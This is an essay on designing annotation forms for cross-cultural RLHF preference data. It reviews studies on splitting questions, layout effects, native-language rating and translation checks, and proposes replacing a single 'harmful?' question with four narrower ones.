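*Safe RLHF* (2023) compared separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness with a single combined question. Raters agreed 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, but 61.7% on the combined question. In quality checks, inspectors approved at least 90% of the labels from the separate questions and less than 80% of those from the combined one.

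*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness did significantly better than models trained on a single preference. The researchers also changed the training method, so the separate judgements may not explain all of the improvement.

Distinguishing what an act is from how good it is requires separate questions. Ma et al. asked such questions about two people with the same test score, one of whom had understated it. Most of the college students in the first sample said that this person did not tell the truth, and 90% said that this person was the more modest of the two, but they split almost evenly over which one deserved more praise. A single question about who had behaved better would have shown the split but not the broad agreement about honesty and modesty.

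Answers to the question about modesty also helped explain participants' evaluations. Those who saw the understater as more modest were less inclined to prefer the truthful person, for example when judging which of the two was warmer. The study doesn't show whether such questions work equally well outside China.

Extra questions take time, and the layout of a form can change the answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 raters in the United States judge whether tweets contained offensive language or hate speech. Everyone saw the same definitions and examples, and raters labelled the same 3,000 tweets under each of five layouts.

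| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

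Raters applied each label least often when both questions were on the same screen. The study can't show which layout gives the most accurate answers. People may overlook things on a crowded screen, or they may feel they should sometimes answer "yes" when hate speech has its own question. Splitting the questions also raised the number of screens per person from 50 to 100, and Kern and colleagues suspect that tired raters did worse in the second half.

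A company that compares countries should therefore use the same layout in all of them. If it used the single screen in one country and separate rounds in another, hate speech labels could differ by almost seven percentage points even if the raters were identical. Kern's team also found that models trained on labels from different layouts made different predictions about the same tweets.

Testing a form on AI models first is cheap but may mislead. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets in twelve ways. Median agreement was 0.91 (1 is perfect) when a design was repeated, but 0.76 when the design changed. Showing tweets in groups of six raised the rate of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four, so one model's reaction to a design is a poor guide even to another model's.

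Reiter and colleagues also report that the share of tweets given each label varied about twice as much across designs for the models as for Kern's human raters. This comparison is rough because the twelve designs included changes the human raters never saw, such as grouping the tweets.

### Accepting more than one reply

A forced choice between two replies doesn't show whether a rater thinks both are fine or both are terrible. A company can instead ask raters whether each reply is acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did in Malaysia. However, their main result is what random answers would have produced.

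This removes the confusion between "worse" and "unacceptable", but a strict rater will accept fewer replies, and the company could mistake that strictness for a difference in values. Forced choices mostly avoid this problem.

Asking both questions keeps the advantages of each. If Claire prefers the plain reply but accepts both, while someone else prefers the plain reply and rejects the modest one, the company can tell Claire's mild preference from the other person's objection. However, annotators have to give three answers per pair instead of one. There is no good evidence yet that chatbots trained on such answers serve different cultures better.

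Raters also need a way to say that they have no view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. Without that option, people who have never thought about modest lies will still pick an answer, and the company may mistake their guesses for a cultural pattern. Repeating a few items helps identify these guesses. In the same paper, removing the most inconsistent raters from one dataset changed the majority label for harm on 18.6% of the prompts.

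### Working in the rater's own language

Raters who work in a second language may misread the text. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) mentions *laowai*, a Chinese word for foreigners that is typically neutral but AI models often interpret as disrespectful. A rater who made the same mistake could label a harmless sentence offensive, even if they drew the boundary of "offensive" where Chinese speakers do.

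For CARE, native speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese ranked nine AI models' replies to 3,490 questions about their cultures and scored each reply from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. One question was whether a gift of 40 yuan in a red envelope is a bad idea. It may be, because the Chinese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death".

Guo and colleagues then trained four small models on the highest- and lowest-scored replies to each question, and compared them with models trained on general preference data translated from English. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers to other CARE questions against answers written by people. Training on CARE produced higher scores than training on the best translated dataset in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and language, although the translated datasets were 3 to 17 times larger. One Llama model's score on Chinese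 culture rose from 3.8 out of 10 to 4.9 with CARE, and to 4.2 with the better of the two translated datasets.

This is good evidence that a small amount of relevant data can beat a large amount of general data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of language. CARE's judgements came from people and dealt with the cultures in the test, whereas the other datasets were synthetic and mostly dealt with qualities such as truthfulness. Native speakers working in English might have done nearly as well on some questions.

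CARE is also weak evidence about moral boundaries. Its main raters were two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese people. When other native speakers rated a sample of the same replies, their scores correlated with the original scores at about .9. But Guo's team deliberately left out highly controversial topics, and people who agree about customs such as red envelopes may still disagree about when a false statement is a lie.

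A better test of the effect of language would give bilingual raters the same replies and randomly assign each to work in one language or the other. The language of the task affected how the Chinese students in Ji and colleagues' study grouped words, so it could affect labels too.

To work in several languages, the company has to pay for translation as well as extra raters. It needs everyone to rate some of the same replies so that it can compare countries, and those replies have to be translated.

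### Checking the translation

A translation can look right and still change the question. *Bu daode*, for instance, is the usual translation of "immoral", but the two terms cover different acts. Translating a Chinese annotation form back into English is a common check, but it would probably not reveal this difference, because *bu daode* would become "immoral" again.

Before the main task, a company could test what a word covers by describing thirty acts to speakers of each language and asking which ones the word fits. If "bullying" covers exclusion in one language but its translation doesn't, the company can choose another word or describe the act instead. Smith and colleagues used cartoons to show that this kind of test works with schoolchildren in 14 countries.

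The pilot can't show why two groups apply a word differently. They may use words with different meanings, or they may share a meaning but disagree about the acts. The pilot is therefore most useful where a language offers several candidate words. Each Chinese candidate for "immoral" covers different acts, so a company may do better to drop the word and ask "Is this wrong?" and "Does it hurt anyone?", though it would have to test the words in those questions too.

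### Asking for reasons

Two raters can give the same label for different reasons. One might reject the kitchen advice because it is dishonest, and another because the woman deserves credit for her work. The company would want to know each rater's reason, because the first objection applies to many other replies about lying and the second to replies about self-promotion.

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a method called reflexive annotating, in which raters add a written reason and relevant facts about their own identity to each label. In a qualitative study with 30 people, this led raters to reflect on how several parts of their identity shaped their judgement and on the limits of their perspective. The paper proposes prompting this reflection earlier, through a conversation before raters label anything. Either method could change the judgement the company wants to record, since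 people who have just thought about their religion may answer differently from people who haven't.

Written reasons take time to write and read. They may also be wrong about what caused the judgement, because people sometimes decide first and look for a justification afterwards. A rater in a hurry can also have a chatbot write one. A company could save time by asking for reasons only where raters disagree, or by offering a short list such as "it is untrue", "it could hurt someone" and "it is rude". However, a list suggests reasons that raters might not have thought of.

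### One question rewritten as four

Suppose a form asks, "Is this reply harmful?" about the chatbot that told the woman to say she had no idea who cleaned the kitchen. Claire answers yes and Lin answers no. The company could replace that question with these four, and tell raters to give their own view:

1. The woman knows that she cleaned the kitchen. If she says she has no idea who did it, is that a lie? (Yes, no, not sure)
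2. Who would be worse off if she said it? (Nobody, the woman, her manager, someone else)
3. How much worse off would that person be, from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "extremely"?
4. Is it acceptable for a chatbot to give this advice? (Yes, no, not sure)

Both raters also answer the third question about two reference replies, which serve as anchoring vignettes. One gives a user the wrong bus time, so he waits ten minutes. The other tells a user with chest pain to wait until Monday before calling a doctor. People everywhere will probably see these harms similarly, so different scores should mostly reflect how each rater uses the scale.

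The table shows three invented pairs of answers. Each is a possible explanation for the same disagreement on the old form.

| | Boundary difference | Evaluation difference | Scale difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old question: harmful? | Claire yes, Lin no | Claire yes, Lin no | Claire yes, Lin no |
| 1. A lie? | Claire yes, Lin no | Both yes | Both yes |
| 2. Who is worse off? | Both say the manager | Both say the manager | Both say the manager |
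| 3. How much? | Both 2 | Both 2 | Claire 4, Lin 2 |
| Late bus | Both 1 | Both 1 | Claire 3, Lin 1 |
| Chest pain | Both 7 | Both 7 | Claire 9, Lin 7 |
| 4. Acceptable? | Both yes | Claire no, Lin yes | Both yes |

In the first case, Claire and Lin expect the same slight consequences and would both allow the advice, but only Claire calls the denial a lie. She had called the reply "harmful" because she counts any advice to lie as harmful. The company needs to decide what its rule about lying covers.

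In the second case, they agree that the woman would be lying and that the lie would have little effect, but Claire thinks a chatbot shouldn't recommend even a small lie. A better definition of "lie" wouldn't change either answer.

In the third case, Claire scores everything two points higher than Lin does. If both call a reply harmful at 3 or above, that habit alone explains why they gave different answers on the old form. The company can correct for it without changing its rules.

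Real answers will often be harder to interpret. If Claire says the denial is a lie and unacceptable, while Lin says it is neither, they draw the boundary of lying differently, but Lin might approve of the advice even if she thought the denial was a lie. The company could test this by showing them both a falsehood told out of modesty that Lin does call a lie. If they answer the second question differently, they may just expect different consequences. Lin might think the woman would be worse off if she took the credit, because her colleagues would resent it.

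The order of the questions may also matter. Someone who has just called the denial a lie could find it awkward to then approve of it. The company can check this by asking half the raters in each country whether the advice is acceptable before asking them whether the denial is a lie.

Four questions take longer to answer than one, and scoring the reference replies adds a little more time, though each rater needs to do that only once or twice per session. A company could use the old question for most replies and the longer form for those its raters disagree about. Nobody seems to have tested a form like this on raters in different countries. A pilot could start with the kitchen advice, a few other modest lies and some ordinary selfish lies, and check whether the answers to the first and fourth questions vary separately.
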